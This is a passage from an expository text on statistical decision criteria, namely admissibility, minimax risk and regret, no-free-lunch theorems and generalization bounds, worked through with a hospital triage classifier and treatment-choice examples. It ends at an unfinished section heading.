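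With 100 records, the minimax rule has a risk of 1/484, or about 0.0021, for a typical error of 4.5 percentage points. The risk of X/n is q(1 − q)/100. It peaks at 0.0025, a typical error of 5 points, when half the patients are urgent. The minimax rule has lower risk only if q is between about 0.29 and 0.71. At the clinic, where 5% of patients are urgent, X/n has a typical error of 2.2 points, less than half that of the minimax rule. If exactly 5 of the 100 records are urgent, the minimax estimate is 9.1%.

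More data narrows the range of q in which the minimax rule has lower risk than X/n. With 10,000 records the range is about 0.43 to 0.57, and even at its centre the minimax rule's risk is only 2% lower. Switching to regret would not help the clinic, because someone who knew q could estimate it with no error, so regret equals risk. Narrowing S would help. If the hospital can rule out urgent shares above 10%, the highest risk of X/n with 100 records is 0.0009, and the formula above is no longer minimax.

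### Dominitz and Manski's alternative to test scores

Developers seldom apply these criteria. They usually compare methods by test scores, which they obtain in one of two ways. In *K-fold cross-validation*, they divide the data into K parts, train a model on all but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. In the *common task framework*, organisers publish a training set, competitors submit models, and a referee scores the models on hidden cases. Netflix ran a contest of this kind to predict how its users would rate films.

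Dominitz and Manski would replace both practices with a calculation:

1. List the possible states. Each state pairs a population that might supply the training data with a population in which someone will use the predictions.
2. Specify the loss from each action in each state.
3. For each state, have a computer draw many artificial training samples, apply the method to each one, and average the resulting losses.
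4. Discard any method that another dominates, and rank the rest by one of the three criteria, preferably highest regret.

The calculation needs no test set because it gives the method's performance in every state directly. They prefer regret to Bayes risk because a prior is useful only if there is a credible basis for it. They prefer regret to minimax risk because a method with low maximum regret is close to the best achievable in every state, which low maximum risk does not ensure.

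Their main application is the choice between watching a patient and treating aggressively. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, works through a version that fits a small tumour that may be malignant. The outcome has value 1 if doctors watch a harmless tumour and 0 if they watch a malignant one. Surgery has value u in both cases, because it removes any cancer and has the same side effects either way. If the chance of malignancy is p, watching has an expected value of 1 − p, so surgery is better when p is above 1 − u. The clinician doesn't know p, estimates it from a sample of similar patients, and acts as if the estimate were correct. In the state p, the expected regret is

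|p − (1 − u)| × the probability that the sample leads to the wrong choice.

The first factor makes this different from an error rate. If surgery becomes worthwhile at p = 50%, a wrong choice does almost no harm to a patient at 49% but a great deal to a patient at 95%.

Suppose that u is ½ and p could be anything. If the clinician has no data and treats all such patients the same way, the highest regret is ½. Tossing a coin for each patient reduces it to ¼, because the clinician is then never certain to be wrong. Operating only if a single earlier patient's tumour was malignant reduces it to 1/16. But using data can also increase the highest regret. If u is 0.9, so that surgery is nearly harmless, the rule based on one earlier patient has a highest regret of about 0.20, while operating on everyone has a highest regret of 0.10. One benign result is weak evidence, and a clinician who follows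 it will sometimes leave a likely cancer in place.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, extend the calculation to four equally large groups of patients whose chances of illness may differ. They compare several ways of predicting illness, and the results depend heavily on both the state space and the loss. With u at ½ and no restriction on the four chances, a straight-line model has a highest regret of 0.34 even with unlimited data, because the true pattern may not be a straight line. If the analyst assumes that the chance of illness never falls from one group to the next, the model's highest regret drops to 0.08.

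Changing the loss alters the ranking. With u at ½ and the four chances again unrestricted, a classifier trained to make as few errors as possible has a highest regret of 0.13 and easily beats the straight line. With u at 0.2, its highest regret is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.20 from ignoring the data and operating on nobody. This is because the classifier recommends surgery when illness is more likely than not, but surgery this harmful is worthwhile only when the probability of illness is above 80%.

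Dominitz and Manski also find that less data is sometimes better. The straight-line model's highest regret is 0.25 with ten patients per group, compared with 0.34 with unlimited data. With unlimited data, a flawed model makes the same mistake every time, but random variation in a small sample sometimes moves the prediction to the correct side of the threshold. They suspect this is connected to the benefit of deliberate randomisation. When each group is predicted from its own patients, the highest regret falls from 0.04 with ten patients per group to zero in the limit.

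### The cost of the calculation

The four-group study needed about 1.3 billion regret calculations for each prediction method. Each group's chance of illness could take 21 values, which gives 194,481 states, and the researchers tried 6,561 combinations of treatment thresholds in each state. With ten groups, the same grid would have about 17 trillion states. The combinations of age, complaint, heart rate and oxygen level in the clinic's desk entries define far more than ten groups.

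Dominitz and Manski write that there is no generally applicable way to search all possible rules for the best one, so an analyst usually has to settle for evaluating a few simple candidates. In a 2022 study of heart attack testing, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a combination of models on almost 250,000 emergency visits, with more than 16,000 facts about each patient. Dominitz and Manski criticise the study's reliance on held-out cases, but concede that their own approach cannot yet handle a problem of that size.

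To make the search more efficient, *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) treats the problem as a repeated game between the decision maker and an opponent who picks the state. In each round, each player makes the best reply to the other's past moves, and the maximum regret of the resulting rules approaches the lowest achievable. At each step, the algorithm also bounds how far the current rule's maximum regret is above that minimum, so the analyst knows when to stop. But finding the opponent's best reply still requires searching a grid of states, which takes most of the effort.

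Even where the calculation is feasible, it is a poor replacement for test data. If the hospital splits its own random sample, f's held-out score is an unbiased estimate of its error rate at the clinic. Dominitz and Manski's statement that cross-validation and common-task scores "cannot yield generalizable lessons" is therefore too strong for this case, though it is fair when the test cases come from an arbitrary source. Manski accepts in a footnote to his 2021 paper that ordinary statistical theory can in principle deal with such splits. The calculation's results follow from the assumed states, so they can't reveal that an assumption is false. If the chance of illness actually decreases from one of the four groups to the next, the 0.08 figure is wrong, and the hospital could find that out only from patient data. The method is most useful to someone who has to choose a training procedure before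 seeing the data, and the hospital would still want to test the resulting model.

### What the hospital may conclude from a ranking

None of the formulas in this section contains the hospital's 5% limit. The hospital would make the same choices if every error rate for A, B and the best achievable classifier were twice as high. Model B would still be the minimax choice, at 36% against 40%. Model A would still be the better choice by regret, at 20 points against 22, and both models would still dominate the coin toss.

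Low regret does not show that a rule is accurate either. For the desk entry where 60% of patients are urgent, marking them all urgent has zero regret but is wrong for 40% of them. A Bayes rule has the lowest average error rate for its weights, but that average may still be high, and the error rate in one of the populations may be far above it.

The hospital's claim that B is minimax therefore means only that neither A nor the coin toss has a lower worst-case error rate under 0/1 loss across these two populations. A different loss or a third population could reverse the ranking. To say how often B errs, the hospital has to report B's error rate, which is at most 18% in either population. That is a worst-case guarantee, but it is well above the limit the hospital set.

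## Checking whether a criterion approves a trivial rule

Calling model B minimax did not show that it errs rarely. It may not even show that B is better than guessing, because in some problems a *trivial rule*, one that ignores the data or the input, is also minimax. Examples include always giving the same answer and tossing a coin. If a trivial rule meets a criterion, a model that meets the same criterion may have learned nothing.

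### An estimator that always answers 7405926

Spanos illustrates the problem for admissibility with two estimators of the unknown mean θ of n normal measurements with variance 1. The first averages the measurements and has an expected squared error of 1/n at every θ. The second, which he calls the crystal ball, ignores the measurements and always gives 7405926, so its squared error is (θ − 7405926)². The crystal ball has the lower expected squared error whenever θ is within 1/√n of 7405926, which is 0.1 if n is 100. If θ is 70, the crystal ball's squared error is about 55 trillion.

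This comparison shows only that the average does not dominate the constant. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson prove in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that no other rule dominates it either. If θ is exactly 7405926, the constant has no error. A rule that dominates it must also have no error there, so it must answer 7405926 for practically every sample that could arise. With normal errors, the same samples could arise under any other value of θ. The rule therefore gives that answer practically always, whatever θ is, which makes it effectively the same rule as the constant. The proof works for any constant.

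The constant rule, which always answers 7405926, is admissible only if measurement errors can be arbitrarily large. If no measurement is ever off by more than 1, a reading of 70 means that θ is between 69 and 71. Another rule can then pick the value closest to 7405926 among those the readings allow. This rule is perfect if θ is 7405926 and beats the constant at every other θ, so the constant is no longer admissible.

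A trivial classifier can be admissible too. "Always urgent" makes no errors in a population where every patient is urgent. If S includes such a population, and every desk entry can occur in it, then any rule that dominates "always urgent" must also mark every entry urgent. So "always urgent" is admissible, although it errs on 95% of the clinic's patients. If the hospital can limit S to populations where at most 10% of patients are urgent, f dominates "always urgent", because f errs on at most 4.8% of patients and "always urgent" errs on at least 90%.

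### A population with the labels reversed

In the two-population example, the coin toss failed both minimax criteria by a wide margin. Now add a third population. It has the same desk entries as population 1, in the same proportions, but every correct answer is reversed, so that "urgent" becomes "not urgent" and the other way round. A fixed rule is right about a case in population 3 exactly when it is wrong about the matching case in population 1:

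R(r, P₃) = 1 − R(r, P₁).

| Rule | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 | Highest error rate | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable | 5% | 10% | 5% | | |
| Model A | 5% | 20% | 95% | 95% | 90 points |
| Model B | 16% | 18% | 84% | 84% | 79 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45 points |

A fixed rule's error rates in populations 1 and 3 add up to 100%, so its highest error rate is at least 50%. The coin toss's highest error rate is exactly 50%, so it is minimax. It is also minimax for regret, because a fixed rule's regrets in populations 1 and 3 add up to 90 points, so its highest regret is at least 45 points, and the coin toss's highest regret is exactly 45.

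Other rules are minimax too. Suppose the hospital follows model B with probability 45/79, about 57%, and otherwise does the opposite of what model A recommends. The error rate is then 50% in populations 1 and 3 but about 45% in population 2. This mixture is minimax for both risk and regret, and it dominates the coin toss, so the coin toss is inadmissible even though it is minimax.

The coin toss does so well here because the rule has to be fixed before anybody sees a labelled case from the population it will serve. With 100 such cases, the hospital could try out model A. If A got about 95 of them right, the hospital would use it, and if A got about 5 right, the hospital would reverse its answers. The highest error rate of this procedure is close to 20%, and the coin toss is no longer minimax. (The no-free-lunch theorems, which come up in the next section, concern state spaces so large that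 training data cannot help in this way.)

### Rules that ignore a clinical trial

A minimax rule may ignore informative data. Economists have studied this mostly for medical and social treatments. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, asked how a planner should use the results of a randomised trial to choose treatments for a varied population. In one simple case, the planner knows how well the old treatment works and has trial data on the new one.

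Suppose the old treatment is known to cure 60% of patients. A planner who never adopts the new one is sure of 60%. If the planner would adopt it after some trial result, the expected cure rate is below 60% when the new treatment cures only 50%, because it could still produce that result by luck. So the minimax choice is to keep the old treatment, even if the new one cured all 1,000 patients in the trial. If the planner knows nothing about either treatment, the worst case is that neither cures anybody. All rules do equally badly in that case, so all of them are minimax.

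*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) traces this concern to Savage's charge of ultrapessimism. It shows that the minimax planner also keeps the old treatment in a wide class of problems where the trial took place elsewhere and its results carry over only approximately.

Training data can be just as useless to a minimax classifier. *Minimax deviation strategies for machine learning and recognition with short learning samples* (Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy, 2018) uses an example from the statistician Herbert Robbins that can be applied to the clinic. Suppose each patient has a risk score, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around +1 for urgent patients and around −1 for the others. Only the share of urgent patients is unknown. A rule that marks patients urgent when their score is above zero misclassifies 15.9%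 of patients, whatever the share. If the share is 50%, no rule can do better, with or without training data. Every rule therefore has a worst-case error rate of at least 15.9%, so the zero-threshold rule is minimax even though it ignores the training records. Yet if the share is 5%, a hospital that had learned this from its records could raise the threshold to about 1.5 and misclassify only 4% of patients.

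Minimax regret leads to a better rule in this case. The fixed threshold has a regret of about 12 points when the share is 5%, and the hospital can reduce that by estimating the share. Schlesinger and Vodolazskiy prove that if S is a finite list of distributions that the data can tell apart, the highest regret of the minimax-regret rule falls to zero as data accumulate. Minimax regret also works well in the simplest trials, where researchers give each of two treatments to the same number of patients and record only whether each patient recovers. A planner who uses it picks the treatment that cured more patients.

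But Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, found that this changes once patients differ in some recorded characteristic. If the treatments' effects may vary with that characteristic in any way, the planner has to treat each of its values as a separate problem. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, describes the extreme case of a continuous measurement, where no trial patient has exactly the same value as the next patient. No trial result is then relevant, and the minimax-regret planner chooses every patient's treatment by tossing a coin. If the planner knows that the old treatment cures 60% of patients with a given value, it instead assigns them the new treatment with probability 40%. These probabilities stay the same even if the new treatment cured everyone in the trial.

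### Replies that defend the criteria

Vassend and colleagues defend admissibility as a filter. They would not normally use a rule if they knew of another that dominated it, but they also write that "Inadmissibility is bad but admissibility isn't anything special." This is a fair defence of the criterion, but in making it they concede the objection as far as reliability is concerned, since a vendor's proof that a model is admissible gives the hospital no reason to install it.

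Admissibility sometimes excludes no rules. Suppose a trial at another hospital measures a treatment's effect there, with normally distributed errors, and the effect here may be somewhat larger or smaller. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible in such a problem. If the true effect at the trial hospital is near zero, the local effect could have either sign. A rule that adopts the treatment more often than its rival then does worse if the local effect is harmful, and one that adopts it less often does worse if the effect is beneficial. To dominate its rival, a rule would therefore have to adopt the treatment exactly as often for every true trial effect near zero, and with normal errors only an identical rule does that. So even the rule of adopting the treatment only when the trial shows harm is admissible. If the trial had measured the local effect directly, admissibility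 would have excluded that rule and the coin toss.

Defenders of minimax regret reply that it avoids the pessimism of minimax risk. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that theorists disagree about whether it does so in general. They interpret the results to mean that, with realistic state spaces, ultrapessimism is mainly a problem for minimax risk. The risk-score example supports their interpretation. The reversed-label and continuous-measurement examples show that the improvement is not guaranteed, as does a recent result about planners who care about something other than the average outcome.

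Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, evaluate rules by a quantile of patients' outcomes, such as the median. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the old treatment succeeds in 50.01% of patients while the new one never succeeds, the median outcome under the old treatment is 1. If a planner consults a trial and picks the wrong treatment only once in 1,000 times, the overall success rate falls to 49.96%, so the median falls to 0 and regret is 1, the highest possible value. Guggenberger and colleagues show that every rule has some state in which its regret is 1, however large the trial. All rules are therefore minimax-regret, including the coin toss. If the old treatment's median outcome is already known, on a scale from 0 to 1, a minimax-regret planner never adopts the new treatment when that median is above ½ and can always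 adopt it when the median is below ½, whatever the trial shows.

There can also be too many minimax-regret rules to settle a decision. In the example of the trial at another hospital, the local effect may differ from the trial's. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that once this difference can exceed about 1.25 standard errors, infinitely many rules are minimax-regret, and the simple rule of adopting the treatment whenever the measured effect is positive is not one of them. If the difference can be up to two standard errors and the measured effect is also two standard errors, one of their minimax-regret rules adopts the treatment for certain and another adopts it with probability 95%. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) covers the limiting case of a completely uninformative trial. Any rule that treats with probability one half on average is then minimax-regret,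 even one that uses the irrelevant results to randomize. If the planner averages the square of regret instead, the only remaining rule is to treat half the population.

A more promising reply is that the state space was too large. It included population 3, in which patients with severe chest pain and low oxygen are all fine while everyone else needs urgent care. Nobody at the hospital thinks this is possible, and without population 3 the coin toss loses again. Opocher argues more generally that the states that determine the worst case are often extreme distributions that are implausible in practice, and that a planner could drop those that the data have since ruled out.

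The continuous measurement also stops being a problem if the planner can bound how much it affects treatment results. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, studied treatments whose results vary with a patient's characteristics only up to some bound. If the bound is small enough, the minimax-regret planner pools the results of different patients, as a physician would. Opocher also describes later work on intermediate bounds, where the best approach is a compromise between each group's own result and the pooled one.

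However, narrowing S does not remove every trivial rule. If the unknown quantity is an average heart rate between 40 and 120, always answering 7405926 is inadmissible, because always answering 120 is better for every value in that range. But always answering 80 is still admissible. If the hospital excludes population 3 only because the coin toss would otherwise be the minimax rule, the minimax result depends on an assumption that nobody has checked.

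### Requiring consistency

Spanos would replace admissibility with consistency as the minimum requirement for an estimator. A consistent estimator converges on the true value as the sample grows. The average of the measurements meets this requirement, but a rule that always estimates 7405926 does not. Spanos argues that an estimator that fails to converge on the true value even with unlimited data is irrelevant to learning about that value.

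Vassend and colleagues reply that real problems always involve finite data, and that we can reasonably prefer whichever estimator has the lower expected error on the data at hand. To illustrate, suppose an estimator returns 7405926 for samples of up to ten million and the average for larger ones. It is consistent, but for a hospital with 5,000 records it is identical to the crystal ball. Consistency is even less informative about f, which will not change as more records come in.

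For finite samples, Spanos asks for full efficiency in addition to consistency. Full efficiency roughly means that the estimator's errors average out to zero and vary as little as the statistical model allows. This requirement excludes the estimator that always returns 7405926 at every sample size, but it also excludes some accurate estimators, including the James-Stein estimator.

### Stein's paradox

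Reporting the hospital's ten unrelated measurements as they are has an expected total squared error of only 10, but it is inadmissible because multiplying each measurement by Stein's 1 − 8/(the sum of their squares) gives a lower expected error whatever the true values are. Answering 7405926 for all ten, regardless of the data, is admissible because no other rule has zero expected error when all ten true values are 7405926.

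The adjustment works because random errors tend to push the measurements, as a group, away from zero. On average, the sum of the ten squared measurements is 10 higher than the sum of the squared true values. If the squared true values sum to 30, the best single multiplier is 30/40, or 0.75, which reduces the expected total error to 7.5. The hospital does not know the 30, but it can estimate it from the measurements, as Stein's multiplier in effect does. The expected total error is then at most 8.3. With only one or two quantities, the estimate is too poor for this kind of adjustment to be an improvement whatever the true values are.

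The quantities need not be related. Vassend and colleagues retell an example by the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris, who combined the batting averages of 18 baseball players with the share of foreign cars in Chicago, using a version of the method that pulls each estimate towards the group average, here about 27%. If 40% of the sampled cars are foreign, the estimated foreign share is below 40%. But if the statistician records the same sample as 60% domestic, the estimated domestic share is below 60%, so the two estimates add up to less than 100%.

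Spanos objects to judging estimators by total error, because this allows a method to lose accuracy on one quantity in exchange for gains on others. For example, if nine of the ten true values are 0 and the tenth is 5, Stein's method estimates the tenth at about 3.8 on average. That bias alone adds 1.4 to the method's expected squared error on the tenth value, while the plain measurement's entire expected squared error is only 1. Spanos also considers the comparison pointless when there is a single measurement of each quantity, because then neither method is consistent. But with n measurements of each quantity, a suitably adjusted version of Stein's method is consistent as well, and it still has the lower expected total error for every n.

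Vassend and colleagues conclude that the right estimate depends on what the person wants. Given the same data, someone who cares about total error should use Stein's adjustment, while someone who cares about each quantity separately should report the measurements. This seems right. If the ten quantities were average waiting times at ten clinics, a health authority planning its overall budget might adjust them all, but the manager of the tenth clinic would have good reason to object to the change in that clinic's figure.

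Inadmissibility is not a serious defect in itself, either. Stein's own estimator is inadmissible because its multiplier is negative when the sum of squares is below 8. This reverses the sign of every estimate, and a multiplier of zero would be better. Vassend and colleagues think statisticians may still use the estimator because it is simple and nearly as accurate as the known estimators that dominate it.

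### Comparing a model with a constant answer and a coin toss

Before the hospital cites a criterion in support of a model, it should calculate the criterion's value for each constant answer and for a coin toss, using the same S and loss. The example here uses f and the cautious classifier, with S containing urgent shares from 3% to 10%. The last column uses the alternative loss of 10 for a missed urgent patient and 1 for a false alarm.

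| Rule | Highest error rate | Highest expected loss, misses counted tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| f | 4.8% | 0.32 |
| Cautious classifier | 14.7% | 0.19 |
| Nobody urgent | 10% | 1.00 |
| Everybody urgent | 97% | 0.97 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.95 |

On error rates, f passes and the cautious classifier fails. Marking nobody urgent even dominates the cautious classifier across this S. No hospital would want a program that misses every heart attack, so the result shows a problem with using the 0/1 loss here. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, both classifiers do far better than any of the trivial rules, and the cautious one has the lowest worst-case loss.

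A fair coin is not always the strongest trivial competitor. With misses counted tenfold, marking patients urgent at random with probability 10/11 gives an expected loss of 0.91 at every urgent share, slightly better than the fair coin's worst case. For the choice between surgery and watching a small tumour, Manski gives a formula for the lowest maximum regret that a clinician can reach without data when treating all similar patients alike. If surgery has value u and the chance of malignancy lies between p₁ and p₂, with 1 − u somewhere between them, it is the smaller of

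(1 − p₁) − u, from operating on everybody, and u − (1 − p₂), from watching everybody.

With u at 0.9 and a chance of malignancy between 2% and 40%, the highest regret is 0.08 for always operating and 0.30 for never operating. Operating on a random 79% of patients lowers it to about 0.06. A prediction method with a highest regret of 0.10 would therefore be worse than using no data, even if it had the lowest regret of all the methods the clinician compared.

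Admissibility has no numerical value to compare, but the hospital can check whether S contains a population in which some constant answer is always right. If it does, the rule that always gives that answer will usually be admissible too.

The same check applies to the hospital's own standard, an error rate of at most 5%. At the clinic, 5% of patients are urgent, so a program that marks nobody urgent meets the standard.

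## Finding what can be guaranteed for every distribution

Suppose the hospital rules nothing out, so that S contains every distribution. It cannot then claim that f's error rate is low throughout S, because the error rate is 100% on some of those distributions. But it can still make a worst-case claim about its estimate of the error rate. Mathematicians can prove that, whatever population the records come from, f's error rate on a random sample of them will probably be close to its error rate in that population.

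When S contains every distribution, training data no longer help as they did in the example with reversed labels, where 100 labelled cases were enough to correct model A. This holds even though a training procedure, unlike f, sees records from the population that its model will serve.

### No free lunch

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give a standard version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Take any training procedure for yes-or-no questions, and any number of training records n below half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution P for which

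- some classifier makes no errors at all, and
- with probability at least 1/7, the procedure returns a model with an error rate of at least 1/8.

Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, worked the proof out in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

To see why the theorem holds at the clinic, suppose that only 2n desk entries occur and that they are equally likely. There are 2²ⁿ ways to assign correct answers to them. The n training records contain at most half of the entries. For any entry v that they don't contain, the assignments can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at v. Both assignments in a pair produce the same training records, so the procedure gives the same answer at v for both, and that answer is wrong for exactly one of them. Averaged over all assignments, the error rate at v is therefore 1/2. At least half of the entries are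 unseen, so the overall average is at least 1/4, and some assignment has an expected error rate of at least 1/4. An error rate that averages at least 1/4 and never exceeds 1 must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

If there are at least k times as many possible inputs as training records, the 1/4 becomes 1/2 − 1/(2k), which approaches 1/2 as k grows. With 100 ages, 50 complaints, 150 heart rates and 30 oxygen levels, the clinic has 22.5 million possible desk entries, or 5,625 for each of its 4,000 training records. Every procedure then has an expected error rate of at least 49.99% for some assignment. A coin toss has an expected error rate of 50% for every assignment, so no procedure's worst case across all distributions can be better than a coin toss's by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

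### Justification relative to a list of candidates

In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved related theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the reasoning with bowls of oatmeal that are tasty or not. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether the oatmeal is hot, distinguish eight kinds of bowl. If the training data cover six of them, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever a procedure predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its accuracy on unseen bowls averages 50% across the four labellings. Wolpert drew the stronger conclusion that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average, so that choosing the classifier with the best validation score has no more formal justification than choosing the one with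 the worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every labelling the same weight. Under equal weights, the bowls already tasted carry no information about the others, so assuming equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert replied that users of an algorithm have to show that the world is more favourable to learning than this assumption implies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that anyone who puts weights on possible worlds must justify them, and that Wolpert does not justify equal weights. They accept the weaker conclusion, which needs no weights, that no procedure that works from data alone does well in every situation where some such procedure does.

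Most standard methods, they continue, don't work from data alone. Empirical risk minimisation also needs a list H of candidate classifiers, and it returns the candidate with the fewest training errors. Its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate on the list by at most

√(ln|H|/(2n)),

where |H| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 4,000 records, this is 4.2 points, whatever the distribution. The reverse method, which returns the candidate with the *most* training errors, has an expected error rate within 4.2 points of the worst candidate. Someone who has settled on a list therefore has a reason to prefer the first method.

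The guarantee resembles a limit on regret, except that the benchmark is the best candidate on the list instead of the best that anyone could do under P. Lin's achievabilism would lead one to expect this lowering of the standard to something achievable. The guarantee is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because when the list is small enough for the bound to be informative, empirical risk minimisation can do badly only under distributions where every candidate does badly.

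The hospital still has to justify the list. If it has reason to believe that some simple combination of age, heart rate and oxygen level identifies urgent patients well, it has reason to trust the best such combination it can find using its data. That belief presumably rests on earlier experience, and relying on that experience needs justification too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the user is left with the ordinary problem of induction. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg notes that the assumptions designers build in also depend on practical considerations, such as how much computation a method needs, and not only on knowledge of the subject.

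### A bound for every candidate at once

The bound on expected error limits a procedure's error averaged over training samples. A second bound limits the gap between observed and true error for all candidates at once, and its derivation takes two steps.

Let R̂(h) be the error rate of classifier h on n independent records. If somebody chose h before seeing these records, an inequality proved by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives

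probability that R̂(h) differs from R(h, P) by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The chance that *at least one* candidate on the list has a gap above ε is no more than the sum of the candidates' separate chances, which is 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

gap ≤ √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every candidate, including the one the procedure selects. Theorists call this property *uniform convergence*. P does not appear in the formula. The table uses a δ of 5%.

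| List of candidates | Largest gap with 10,000 records | Records needed for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.014 | 18,400 |
| A million classifiers | 0.030 | 87,500 |
| Every setting of a network with a million 32-bit weights | 33.3 | 111 billion |

The first row applies to a finished model on a held-out test set. Going from one candidate to a million only about doubles the gap, because the gap depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the network has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and even the logarithm of that is about 22 million. The resulting gap of 33.3 is 3,330 percentage points, while two error rates can't differ by more than 100. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. This one stays vacuous until the hospital has about 11 million records.

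Counting the rules in a list can greatly exaggerate how flexible the list is. The rule "urgent if the heart rate is at least t" has infinitely many versions, one for each t. For any single patient, some version marks the patient urgent and another does not. But for two patients with different heart rates, no version marks only the one with the slower heart rate urgent. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs on which a list can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it is 1 for this list. Counting adjustable numbers can also understate flexibility, since a family of sine curves with one adjustable number has infinite VC dimension.

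For yes-or-no classification, uniform convergence holds if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The gap then shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of records. The "only if" part follows from the no-free-lunch proof. If a list of classifiers can produce every pattern of labels on 2n inputs, then it contains a perfect classifier for every assignment in that proof, but n records are too few to find it reliably.

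### A small gap with a large error

Suppose the list contains only the rule "everybody is urgent". With 10,000 records the gap is at most 1.4 points, so the hospital would estimate the rule's error rate accurately, but the rule is wrong about 95% of the clinic's patients.

For longer lists, the gap bound implies that the true error rate of the candidate with the fewest training errors is at most twice the gap above the best candidate's. With a million candidates and 10,000 records, twice the gap is about 6 percentage points. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split a model's error into *approximation error*, which is the best candidate's error rate, and *estimation error*, which is how much higher the selected candidate's error rate is. A longer list can reduce the approximation error, but it tends to increase the estimation error. The theorem limits only the estimation error. If physicians decided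 their verdicts by tossing coins, the bound would still hold, but every candidate would be wrong half the time.

The guarantee also needs care once the hospital has seen its data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, warns that a small gap can be highly probable before sampling without being probable for the selected classifier after sampling. Suppose a list contains a million independent coin-toss classifiers, each with a true error rate of 50%. In about one in a thousand samples of 10,000 records, some candidate will show a training error below 47%. Whenever the hospital sees such a result, the 3-point bound has certainly failed, but the guarantee is still correct because such samples are rare.

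The hospital needs a further argument to draw a conclusion about the classifier in hand. Sterkenburg mentions one from Ronald Fisher, that either the gap is small or something exceptional has happened, and it is reasonable to dismiss the second possibility. Another, from Neyman, is that someone who always acts as if the gap were small will rarely go wrong in the long run. Sterkenburg accepts such guarantees as justification without settling which argument is right. Under either argument, the hospital would still need a prior to claim a 95% probability that this classifier's error is below some figure.

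### Networks that can memorise their training data

In a 2017 paper, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard deep networks easily fit random labels, which limits how much uniform convergence can explain about them. They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object or animal. It made no errors on the training photographs and classified about 86% of new ones correctly. When they trained the same network with random labels, it again made no training errors but classified only 10% of new photographs correctly, the rate expected by chance.

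The gap between training and true error was therefore 14 points with real labels and 90 with random ones. A uniform bound depends only on the list and the number of records, which were the same in both cases. Any valid bound of this kind must therefore be at least 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 with real labels. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a companion to the 2026 paper, acknowledges that the theory seems poorly suited to explaining how such networks handle new cases.

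Before seeing the data, the hospital can instead assign larger shares of δ to classifiers with shorter descriptions. If a classifier takes C bits to describe in a suitable code, it gets the share δ/2^C, and C × ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the formula. With 10,000 records, a classifier that takes 100 bits has a gap of at most 6.0 points, and one that takes 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 18.7. A network trained in the usual way takes millions of bits, so the bound is useful only if somebody can compress the network drastically without making it much less accurate.

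Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for language models with billions of weights. They studied training in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance by running code the model wrote, and the model learns from the result. Their bound accounts only for the change that this training makes to an existing model. They first trained a "teacher" with no limit on its size. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers, in the extreme case only one, and rounded those numbers off. The bound depends only on the student, however large the teacher was.

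On average, the student's changes are 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds that of the original model by 9–51% and comes within 6–11% of what Zhu and colleagues measured for the trained student. These are useful guarantees for models of this size. They cover new questions from the same distribution as the training questions, and they apply to the student, so a company can't cite them for the teacher it deploys. The theorem also requires that the original model was fixed independently of the training questions. If that model had already seen them, a calculation that counted only the compressed size of the later change would make the guaranteed accuracy too high.

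Other recent bounds are "non-vacuous" in a weaker sense, usually meaning only that they guarantee better performance than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on its average loss in predicting the next piece of text. Random guessing would give a loss of 15.62 bits, and the observed loss is 7.37. The bound corresponds to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely pieces of text, and the observed loss to guessing among about 165. That bound used a calibration sample of 200,000. With 32,000, it rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) obtains non-vacuous bounds without compression for networks that read handwritten digits, by using training methods that limit how much any one record can affect the result.

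### Why no formula is tight for every model

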